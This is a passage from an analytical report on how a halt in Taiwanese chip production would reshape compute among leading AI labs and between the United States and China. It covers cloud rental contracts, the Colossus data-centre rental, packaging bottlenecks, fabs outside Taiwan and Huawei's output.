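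Public filings contain less information about the other side of these deals. Google's and Amazon's agreements with Anthropic appear in the suppliers' filings only inside larger totals, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI's terms are even harder to check because it has filed for a listing only confidentially. CoreWeave has disclosed $22 billion of contracts signed with OpenAI in 2025, but the total gives little idea of what would happen in a shortage.

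### Landlords with shares in their tenants

Several companies that rent chips to AI labs have also invested in them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at about $74 billion in an April filing. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth around $135 billion in late 2025, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, which also reports that Microsoft planned to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent, has also invested in Anthropic.

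Amazon and Microsoft have a good reason to keep serving Anthropic and OpenAI, because each would damage its own investment by depriving the lab of computing power. Neither has a leading lab of its own that could use the chips instead. Google's incentives are more mixed, because it owns DeepMind and has also invested in Anthropic. It would gain if DeepMind pulled ahead, but it would lose cloud revenue and part of its investment if Anthropic fell behind.

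The shares don't guarantee the labs anything, though. Amazon has no voting rights or board seat at Anthropic, so its interest is mostly financial, and a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors and competitors, and that their interests may differ from its own.

### Renters could outbid weaker tenants

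OpenAI and Anthropic could grow without taking chips from Google or Meta. They could seek compute that no leading lab uses, much of which belongs to other cloud companies. Of the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, the five labs used 6.1 million, Google and Meta put 2.7 million to other uses, and Chinese companies had about 5%. Subtracting these leaves roughly 2.6 to 6.4 million H100e. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because this calculation subtracts Anthropic's rented Google chips twice.

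That pool is at least about as large as all the compute Google and Meta could divert combined, and may be more than twice as large. If Google had moved all its other internal compute to DeepMind, the lab would have had 2.3 million H100e in total. OpenAI could have matched that by taking over between 9% and 22% of the pool.

Anthropic's accounts suggest it could afford to bid high. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, about 15% of its $16.3 billion in revenue. It also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it could supply. If extra chips brought in revenue at the same rate, Anthropic could pay several times the usual rent for them and still cover the cost. A smaller company running an open-weight model at low prices probably couldn't pay that much.

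But the contracts that protect Anthropic from its cloud providers also protect weaker customers. Epoch AI notes that long-term cloud contracts already cover much of the compute outside the leading labs. Anthropic would have to wait for those contracts to end or pay the customers to give them up, and they would ask for a lot because chips would be scarce. Even without a halt, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks that buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

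Owners would therefore have an advantage in speed, while renters could use a larger pool of chips at a higher price. How quickly chips can change hands matters a good deal, and two rival labs provide the clearest example so far.

### Colossus 1, a data centre that changed sides

SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 to train and run its Grok models. By the end of 2025 it held about 230,000 Nvidia chips, equal to roughly 280,000 H100e by Epoch AI's more detailed count. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced it would rent the whole site. The final agreements also covered part of the newer Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX handed over capacity during May and June at a reduced fee, moving more compute in about two months than SpaceXAI had used in total at the end of 2024.

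Moving only Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-2025 estimates would raise Anthropic's compute from 1.19 to 1.47 million H100e and lower SpaceXAI's from 0.62 to 0.34 million. Anthropic would then have more than four times as much compute as SpaceXAI, up from about twice as much, and OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would shrink from 46% to 19%.

Anthropic paid a high price for the rental. If the Colossus 2 chips in the deal were Blackwells, the original rent was a little over $3 per H100e-hour, about twice the $1.30 to $1.60 that Epoch AI derives from a survey of cloud prices in August 2025. The deal therefore supports the idea that a well-funded tenant can get more compute by paying more, even from a direct competitor.

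SpaceX may have been unusually willing to rent out its chips, though. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok. Connections to its other data centres, more than 10 miles away, were reportedly too slow, and Colossus 1 mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX described the rental in its prospectus as a way to earn money from unused capacity, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. On either account, the chips were worth less to SpaceX than to Anthropic. SpaceX was also receiving newer chips at Colossus 2, and a halt would have stopped those deliveries. An owner that could not replace its chips might well have kept them, even if they were hard to use.

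The reported trouble with Grok is also relevant to the headroom at Google and Meta. Chips that work well for recommendations or for many small cloud customers may be spread across sites that are hard to combine for training a large model. A lab could still use them to answer users' questions, which needs less communication between sites, and free its better-connected chips for training. But it would gain less than the H100e figures suggest.

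### SpaceX can take the chips back

Elon Musk said that SpaceX had asked for a short lease with Anthropic so that it could reclaim the capacity if its own needs grew, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily move the chips to other customers or use them for its own models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces both statements and shows how the terms changed after June. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX completes delivery, which should happen in December 2026.

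Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX under two agreements. Neither side can give notice to end the first before January 2027 or the second before March 2027. The notice period is 90 days, so the earliest the agreements could end is between April and June 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft as mostly non-cancelable. In a halt, SpaceX could therefore reclaim its capacity from Anthropic more easily than the other three could.

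The SpaceX chips are also a large part of Anthropic's compute. If the price per H100e has not changed since June, $3.1 billion a month pays for about 1.3 million H100e. Anthropic would have about 4.8 million at the end of 2026 if its compute had grown as fast as its spending, so without the SpaceX chips it would lose more than a quarter of that total. OpenAI's projected lead over Anthropic would rise from 10% to about 50%, and SpaceXAI would have 1.3 million H100e more than before.

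SpaceX would give up a lot of income if it kept its chips for its own lab. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November Musk said that Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That would depend on SpaceX being able to keep building. If new chips stopped arriving, SpaceX would have to choose between renting chips to Anthropic and using them in its own lab, and from the spring of 2027 it could act on that choice within three months.

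## The case that labs with chips made outside Taiwan would gain

A lab could also pull ahead during a halt by receiving new chips while its rivals received none. TSMC has a plant in Arizona, Samsung and Intel make advanced chips in South Korea and the United States, and several companies are adding packaging capacity in both countries. Apart from Huawei's chips, which serve Chinese developers, these plants would provide most of the remaining supply. On this view, even a small number of new chips could move a lab far up the ranking, because other labs' computing power would not be growing.

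Suppose a halt at the end of 2025 cut production to a tenth of that year's level, from 13.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) a year to 1.33 million. The world had 20 million H100e at the time. If every lab received new chips in proportion to what it already had, each lab's compute would grow by less than 7% in a year and the ranking would stay the same. But if all the new chips went to one lab with 10% of the world's compute, or 2 million H100e, that lab's compute would grow by two-thirds.

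None of the five leading labs had that much at the end of 2025, so the effect on any of them would have been larger:

| Lab | Compute at end of 2025 (million H100e) | With a tenth of 2025's production added | Growth | Share of 2025's production needed to pass OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 3.07 | 76% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 2.91 | 84% | 1.2% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 2.52 | 112% | 4.1% |
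| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 2.33 | 133% | 5.6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 1.95 | 215% | 8.4% |

Any of the five labs would have ranked first, even SpaceXAI. But the example assumes that a tenth of production survives and that one lab gets all of it.

### AI uses few of the wafers but nearly all of the packaging

The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge wafers, according to Epoch AI.

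If these designers had outbid phone makers for every leading-edge wafer that year, they would have had about eight times as many wafers. Buying all the remaining CoWoS packaging capacity would have increased their share of it by at most 11%. Phone chips use simpler packaging, so phone makers have little CoWoS capacity to give up.

Epoch AI infers these shares from company revenue and from estimates of chip sizes and yields, so the 12% could be off by a few points. An error that small wouldn't matter much, given the gap between 12% and 90%.

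By the same figures, a tenth of 2025's production would require roughly 40,000 leading-edge wafers and 54,000 CoWoS wafers a year. CoWoS wafers carry the silicon layer that connects processors to memory. Epoch AI puts the supply of leading-edge wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million, so the four designers used about 400,000. They also used at least about 540,000 CoWoS wafers. That number is higher because each finished package takes up more area than the processor inside it.

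### Arizona could supply the wafers

TSMC's first plant in Phoenix has been producing in volume since late 2024. It uses N4, a process in the 5-nanometre family, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of it. According to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*, TSMC is installing machines in a second plant and aims to start volume 3-nanometre production there in the third quarter of 2027. It plans to open a third, for more advanced processes, by the end of the decade.

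TSMC's customers have given some idea of how much the first plant makes. At the groundbreaking for the fifth plant on 4 December 2026, Apple's Tim Cook said the site would make more than 100 million chips for Apple products during the year. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD had shipped millions of server processors made there. According to Trading Center, these counts don't show how many wafers each customer uses, because that also depends on the size of the chips and how many of them work.

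If a wafer yields 500 to 1,000 working chips, which is plausible for phone and watch processors, Apple's order takes roughly 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a year. The 40,000 wafers in the example would be a fifth to two-fifths of that. Arizona could therefore make enough wafers for a tenth of 2025's AI chips if Apple or another customer gave up that much capacity.

Those customers would not give up their places easily. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked at the ceremony that he had no more wafers to share, and that Su asked him for more a few minutes later. In a halt, Apple would be short of chips too. AI companies could offer it a lot of money for its place, but Apple might prefer to have phones to sell.

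Arizona's share of TSMC's production should grow. In April 2025 Wei said the finished site would hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* also reports a goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month across all processes, about three times what the four AI chip designers used in 2025. TSMC has since added more plants to the plan but has not said when the site will be finished.

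### But the wafers still go to Taiwan

TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even the AI chips it makes in Arizona must be sent to Taiwan for packaging before they can be used. Mint reported in December 2026 that this was still the case. When Nvidia celebrated its first Arizona-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025, all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, according to I-Connect007's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025).

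How much this matters depends on the cause of the halt. In a blockade, new Blackwell wafers would pile up in Arizona. TSMC could store them until a packaging plant elsewhere was ready, which would speed up the recovery, but labs would get no usable chips from them until then.

An earthquake could have the opposite effect if it damaged TSMC's wafer plants but spared its packaging lines and the airports. Taiwan would then have plenty of idle packaging capacity, and wafers from Arizona would be extremely valuable. In 2025, each leading-edge wafer used for AI yielded about 33 H100e on average. At that rate, the 100,000 to 200,000 wafers that Apple may be using would yield 3.3 to 6.6 million H100e a year, or a quarter to a half of 2025's production. That is well above the tenth in the example, so the case for this view is much stronger after such an earthquake than in a blockade.

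### Packaging outside Taiwan

The main packaging project in the United States belongs to Amkor, an American company that packages chips for other firms. I-Connect007 expected its Arizona plant to open in 2027 or 2028. Amkor said in September 2026 that customers had already committed to more factory space than the 33,000 square metres in the plant's first phase. The company plans to add another 60,000 square metres, but construction will begin in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.

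Chen (2026) reports in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June 2026 to expand packaging in the state. TSMC also plans two packaging plants of its own there. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that TSMC gave no construction timetable when it announced its latest expansion in July 2026.

South Korea may be able to add packaging sooner. Amkor has operated in Gwangju since the 1990s, so it already has trained staff there, and two of the three HBM makers are also in South Korea. Amkor broke ground on a new building for AI packaging in November 2026, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026), but the building would not be ready in time for a halt in early 2027.

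Intel has the most developed alternative to CoWoS. Its method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), joins chips with small silicon bridges set into the base of the package. CoWoS instead places the chips on a larger silicon layer. Intel already packages its own server processors with EMIB and is expanding its packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia.

But Intel is short of substrates, the bases that EMIB needs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* reports that Intel expects about 40% more substrate capacity in the second half of 2027, and that its shortages will be worst in the first half. An AI company that turned to Intel on the day of a halt would compete for substrates with Intel's own processors.

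To process the 54,000 CoWoS wafers in the example, the world outside Taiwan would need a capacity of about 4,500 a month, roughly a third of what TSMC had at the end of 2023. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 a month then and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, which suggests that a company can add this capacity quite fast. But TSMC had experienced engineers and established suppliers, many of which would be out of reach in a blockade. Replacing a tenth of 2025's production seems possible within two years but unlikely within one. Replacing a tenth of 2026's much larger production would take longer.

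Some Nvidia chips avoid the packaging problem. I-Connect007 points out that the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation chip, does not need CoWoS and that Nvidia could have it made entirely in the United States. It uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and lacks Nvidia's fastest connections between chips, which makes it a poor choice for training a frontier model. But a lab could use it to run smaller models and free its better chips for training.

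### Memory and servers

Memory would be a smaller problem at first. Each HBM stack sits on a base chip that controls it. The memory makers produce this chip themselves for HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell chips. For the next generation, HBM4, SK Hynix buys the base chip from TSMC, while Samsung and Micron make their own. Micron has chosen TSMC for the version after HBM4.

A long halt would hurt production of SK Hynix's newest memory but not Samsung's. Samsung also makes leading-edge wafers and has its own advanced packaging, so it is the only company that could produce every main part of an AI chip without TSMC.

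Server assembly would probably not be the main bottleneck either, because the plants in Mexico would have far fewer chips to install. But those plants still rely on Taiwan for some parts, so they could run short of even ordinary ones, such as circuit boards.

### Why a design cannot simply move to another maker

A design for TSMC's process will not work in a Samsung or Intel plant. Engineers build a chip from standard circuits that the manufacturer provides for one process. Another manufacturer's circuits differ in size, speed and power use, so the engineers have to lay out the chip again and check that signals still arrive on time. They then need new masks (the stencils used to print the circuits) and test chips to find any faults. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* says getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and gives this as one reason designers stay with TSMC.

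Tesla's AI5 chip, which will run in robots and data centres, shows how much of the work a second manufacturer has to repeat. Tesla has hired both TSMC and Samsung to make it, and Samsung had to complete a separate version. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that this version reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, by July 2026. Samsung plans to mass-produce chips for Tesla in 2027, so going from tape-out to mass production will take about six months or more. Most of the design work comes before tape-out.

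Even revising an existing chip can take more than a year. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that Samsung was revising Tesla's older AI4 chip for production around the middle of 2027. A designer that began moving a much larger AI chip to Samsung on the day of a halt would probably wait two years or more for production.

Moving a design from one TSMC plant to another is easier if both use the same process. TSMC could make more Blackwells in Arizona, and probably also Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPUv6, which use 5-nanometre processes. Production of Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 would have to wait for the 3-nanometre plant. So until late 2027, Arizona would be most useful to labs that run Nvidia chips or older designs from Amazon and Google.

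Packaging has the same problem. A chip laid out for TSMC's CoWoS does not have its connections in the right places for Intel's EMIB, so Intel could not just take over packages that TSMC had stopped making.

### Samsung and Intel have room, but few AI designs

Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, is only now starting up. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) describes a trial run this month, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* gives early 2027 as the date for full-scale production. Samsung also makes 2-nanometre chips in South Korea.

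Samsung wastes more of each wafer than TSMC does. The Korea Herald's *Samsung's Taylor fab nears production as Tesla adds third chip order* cites industry estimates from April 2026 that 50% to 60% of Samsung's 2-nanometre chips work, compared with 80% to 90% of TSMC's. At the midpoints of those ranges, Samsung would need about 55% more wafers to make as many working chips of the same size.

Intel is making chips with its most advanced process, 18A, at one Arizona plant and equipping a second next door. Nearly all of its production is for its own products. Intel (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion for its manufacturing arm, but subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company's total. Outside customers therefore probably provided about $0.4 billion, or 6% of the arm's revenue. Intel could offer some of its plants to AI companies in an emergency,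 but no frontier lab has a large AI chip ready to be made in them.

### Which labs have a claim on this capacity

Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and Elon Musk's companies have all made, or reportedly made, some chipmaking arrangement outside Taiwan. Google has gone less far. The Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported in July 2026 that Google was considering Samsung's technology for some future TPUs.

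| Company | Arrangement | What still depends on Taiwan or is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell wafers from TSMC Arizona, packaging from Amkor | Most packaging, until Amkor expands |
| Microsoft | Intel's EMIB packaging for its own AI chips | Processor wafers from TSMC |
| Anthropic | Reported contract with Samsung for its own chip | Samsung has not begun production |
| Tesla | AI5 and AI6 chips from Samsung | Mass production begins in 2027 |
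| SpaceX and Tesla | Terafab, a chip plant of their own | Construction began in October 2026 |

Microsoft's agreement is an example of partial independence. Microsoft (2026) said in November that it was the first company to announce the use of EMIB for its own Azure chips. But the deal does not include Intel wafers, and TSMC makes the processors for Microsoft's Maia 200 and 300 chips, as Schilling notes in *Für eigene KI-Beschleuniger*. Once TSMC's second Arizona plant opens, Microsoft could in principle have 3-nanometre processors made there and packaged by Intel in New Mexico. It would then be one of the first companies able to get a large AI chip without sending anything to Taiwan. Microsoft's own lab is not among the leaders, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from it, would be the most likely to benefit.

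#### Anthropic and Samsung

Anthropic may be the frontier lab closest to having a chip made entirely without TSMC, though its plans are unclear. In early July 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design. Two weeks later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a report that Samsung had won the contract. In October, DonanımHaber's *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir* still treated the deal as unconfirmed.

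DonanımHaber describes a first run of about 200,000 chips, each capable of about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It calls the order small because such projects usually involve millions of chips. But the run would equal about 400,000 H100e (200,000 × 4,000 ÷ 1,979). Adding that to Anthropic's projected 4.8 million H100e at the end of 2026 would cut OpenAI's lead from 10% to about 1%.

The planned chip would use HBM3E, and Samsung could package it with its own technology, so every main step could take place outside Taiwan. Timing is the larger problem, because any commercial chip would likely be years away, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic could partner with Samsung to build its first custom AI chip* (2026). Anthropic would also need new servers, networking and cooling to use it. If the labs kept growing normally, 400,000 H100e arriving in 2028 or 2029 would matter little,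 because the labs would have many times more compute by then. If a halt had stopped their growth, the chips would still add about 8% to Anthropic's compute whenever they arrived.

#### Musk's companies

Tesla has the firmest contract with Samsung. Samsung and TSMC will both make Tesla's AI5 chip, and Samsung alone will make the next one, AI6, under a $16.5 billion agreement that runs to 2033. Tesla could therefore keep receiving some advanced chips if a halt began after Samsung's Taylor plant reached full production.

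SpaceXAI would benefit from Tesla's AI5 chips only if Tesla passed them on. Musk runs both companies, but Tesla has its own shareholders and uses for the chips. The Korea Herald reports that AI5 will go first to Tesla's Optimus robots and data centres. Kim's *Samsung gears up for Tesla AI5 chip production* gives a target of up to 2,500 trillion operations per second, or about 1.3 H100e if that refers to 8-bit arithmetic. On the end-2025 figures, SpaceXAI would have needed nearly 900,000 AI5 chips to pass OpenAI.

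AI5 is also designed to run models in cars and robots, and might do badly at training a frontier model. Tesla's current AI4 uses ordinary graphics memory. If AI5 also lacks HBM, Samsung could make it without advanced packaging, but the slower memory would limit how well it ran large models.

SpaceX and Tesla hope to eventually make chips for themselves. Their planned Terafab complex in Grimes County, Texas, would combine wafer production, packaging and testing on one site. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* puts the cost of the first phase at $16.8 billion and of the whole project at $55 billion to $119 billion. Intel has joined the project, and TSMC is discussing a role. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that TSMC could sublease part of the site, in which case some of Terafab's production might go to TSMC's other customers.

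Wei has said a new chip plant takes two to three years to build. Even at TSMC's pace, Terafab would not produce chips before late 2028, and SpaceX and Tesla have never run a leading-edge plant. Terafab could give SpaceXAI a large advantage in a halt around 2030, or in one that lasted several years, but almost none in a halt that began now and ended within two years.

#### Nvidia

Nvidia probably has the largest claim on AI chip production outside Taiwan. In July 2026 it agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand chip packaging in Arizona (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). A later agreement for South Korea brought Nvidia's commitments to $3 billion, according to Amkor. These payments should put Nvidia among the first customers served when the new packaging lines open.

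But Nvidia sells to almost every American lab or its cloud provider, so its chips probably wouldn't all go to one lab unless a government ordered it. OpenAI would probably gain somewhat on DeepMind, which relies mainly on TPUs. If Nvidia shipped 5% of 2025's production in a year, or 0.67 million H100e, and OpenAI received a fifth of it, OpenAI would gain 0.13 million H100e. On the end-2025 figures, its lead over DeepMind would grow from 10% to about 19% if DeepMind received nothing. Anthropic could rent a similar number of Nvidia chips to make up most of the ground it would otherwise lose.

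## Whether Chinese developers would catch up with American ones

Factories in mainland China would keep making AI chips during a halt in Taiwan, and most of those chips would go to Chinese developers. The American labs would all stop adding computing power at about the same time, so their order could stay the same while Chinese developers gained on all of them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, describes two production systems that regulation has separated. One designs chips in the United States and makes them mostly in Taiwan, and the other does both in China.

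The two systems overlap. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contained processors from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so a halt in Taiwan would disrupt its production less.

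### How far behind China starts

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch's separate count by owner puts Chinese companies' share at only about 5% at the end of 2025, so China's share is uncertain by a factor of two.

Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, includes these chips in its estimate of 2.8 million H100e, about an eighth of the world's total. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, was nearly the same.

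| Source of China's compute | Median (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Effect of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 | Installed chips stay, new imports stop |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 | Installed chips stay, new supply dries up |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 | Production mostly continues |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 | Depends on foreign owners and American rules |

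The smuggled share may be larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled compute at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute inside China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure draws on two estimates. For the first, Epoch added up the chips reported missing in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100e, most of them in two large cases. It discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. The detection rate is little more than a guess, since Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

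Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held 81,000 H100e in November 2026. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the site with the most compute. Horinger draws 170 megawatts, which is 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives for Colossus 2. It therefore provides less than half as much compute per megawatt. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that China is short of chips rather than electricity.

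China may have a larger site than Horinger. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had switched on part of a one-gigawatt site in August 2026. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, the full site would have about 480,000 H100e, less than half as much as Colossus 2.

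### How much Huawei can make without foreign memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each is much weaker than an Nvidia chip, so together they would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's chips. Other estimates are similar or lower. The Hudson Institute cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect.

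Memory limits Huawei's production more than processors do. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

- About 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT.
- About 430,000 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.
- About 240,000 are a faster version of the 950 with Chinese HBM.
- About 80,000 are the same faster version with smuggled HBM.

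The 990,000 chips with Chinese memory provide roughly as much computing power as 500,000 H100s, since each Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as an H100. The rest of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign parts, and Epoch expects the stockpile of those parts to run out this year.

Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Its optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, which assumes that China begins processing 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. Some analysts expect 1.4 million wafers a month. CXMT also has to fix its manufacturing. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of the company's HBM3, a type South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, is usable.

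### How many years catching up would take

A rough estimate needs an American total that has stopped growing and a rate of Chinese production. The calculation here makes these assumptions:

- American growth stops at the end of 2026. If the world's 20 million H100e grew 2.6-fold during the year, the total is now about 52 million, and a 72% share gives the United States 37 million.
- China starts with 3.6 million H100e. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress estimate of 4.6 million for 2026, of which about 1 million is rented abroad and might not survive a halt.
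- No chips wear out, and Chinese developers install Huawei's chips as soon as it makes them.

China would then be about 34 million H100e behind. The last column of the table shows how long a single Chinese developer would need to match OpenAI if it started with nothing and received every chip Huawei made. That column uses the spending-based projection of 5.2 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2026.

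| Huawei's production after the halt | Years for China to match the United States | Years for one developer to match OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 rate, Chinese memory only (0.5 million H100e a year) | 68 | 10 |
| 2026 rate, all memory sources (0.88 million a year) | 38 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's optimistic growth to 2030, then level | 5 | 3 |

The last row uses 1 million H100e in 2028 and 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch's range. Steady growth between Epoch's estimates gives about 0.35 million in 2027 and 3.9 million in 2029, so most of the catching up would happen in 2030 and 2031. By the end of 2028, two years into the halt, Huawei would have closed 4% of the gap between the countries.

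Including other Chinese chip designers would shorten these times somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production, so the 38 years would fall to 31.

A halt could also ease China's worst shortage, which is of HBM. South Korean companies would have few TSMC processors to attach their HBM to, so they would have a lot to sell and a strong reason to ask for looser export controls. Smugglers would also find HBM easier to buy. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as China could supply to Huawei in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to 11 million H100e that year. At that rate, China would match the frozen American total around the end of 2030. However, Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible in normal conditions, and SMIC would have to make enough processors to go with the memory.

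However, H100e probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia chips. Better software would narrow the gap with Nvidia, and a halt would give Chinese labs more reason to write it.

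#### Would a later halt favour China?

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that a disruption in Taiwan would leave the United States more vulnerable if China became independent of Taiwanese manufacturing first. This is right about new production, but American developers would also have many more chips by the time of a later halt. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100 chips in 2028. Huawei would need almost seven years to match that at the rate optimistically projected for 2030. A later halt would help China only if its production grew fast enough to outweigh the growing American stock, and Epoch's estimates through 2028 suggest that it won't.

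### China would lose foreign chips too

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead in a conflict because China also gets many of its chips from Taiwan. Washington would almost certainly stop legal chip sales to China and pursue smugglers harder. The post leaves open which country would come out ahead and suggests that the answer depends on how quickly each could expand production at home. American developers would have TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel, while Chinese plants would probably keep running unless the United States bombed them.

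Newer figures support the claim that China relies on foreign chips. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the total. Chips rented abroad would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million increase. A halt would stop most of that growth because the companies that rent out these chips could not buy more.

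Chinese developers might also lose chips they already rent, because American labs would be looking for compute and could offer the owners more money. The United States could also cut off Chinese customers using a rule of 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it consistently. It now estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's supply but a third of the compute suitable for training its most advanced models.

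The loss would affect some labs quickly. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are better protected because they reportedly hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

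Legal imports matter less than the forum post assumes. The United States has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Beijing has effectively blocked them to encourage the use of Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times. Since China is already refusing these imports, a halt wouldn't reduce them. However, many H200s are reportedly stored in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in when it needed them.

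Epoch AI found that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which is consistent with the post's argument. But that estimate covers all kinds of chips across the whole economy. A shortage of ordinary chips could badly hurt Chinese factories without reducing Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips by the same proportion.

### What China would gain by capturing TSMC's plants

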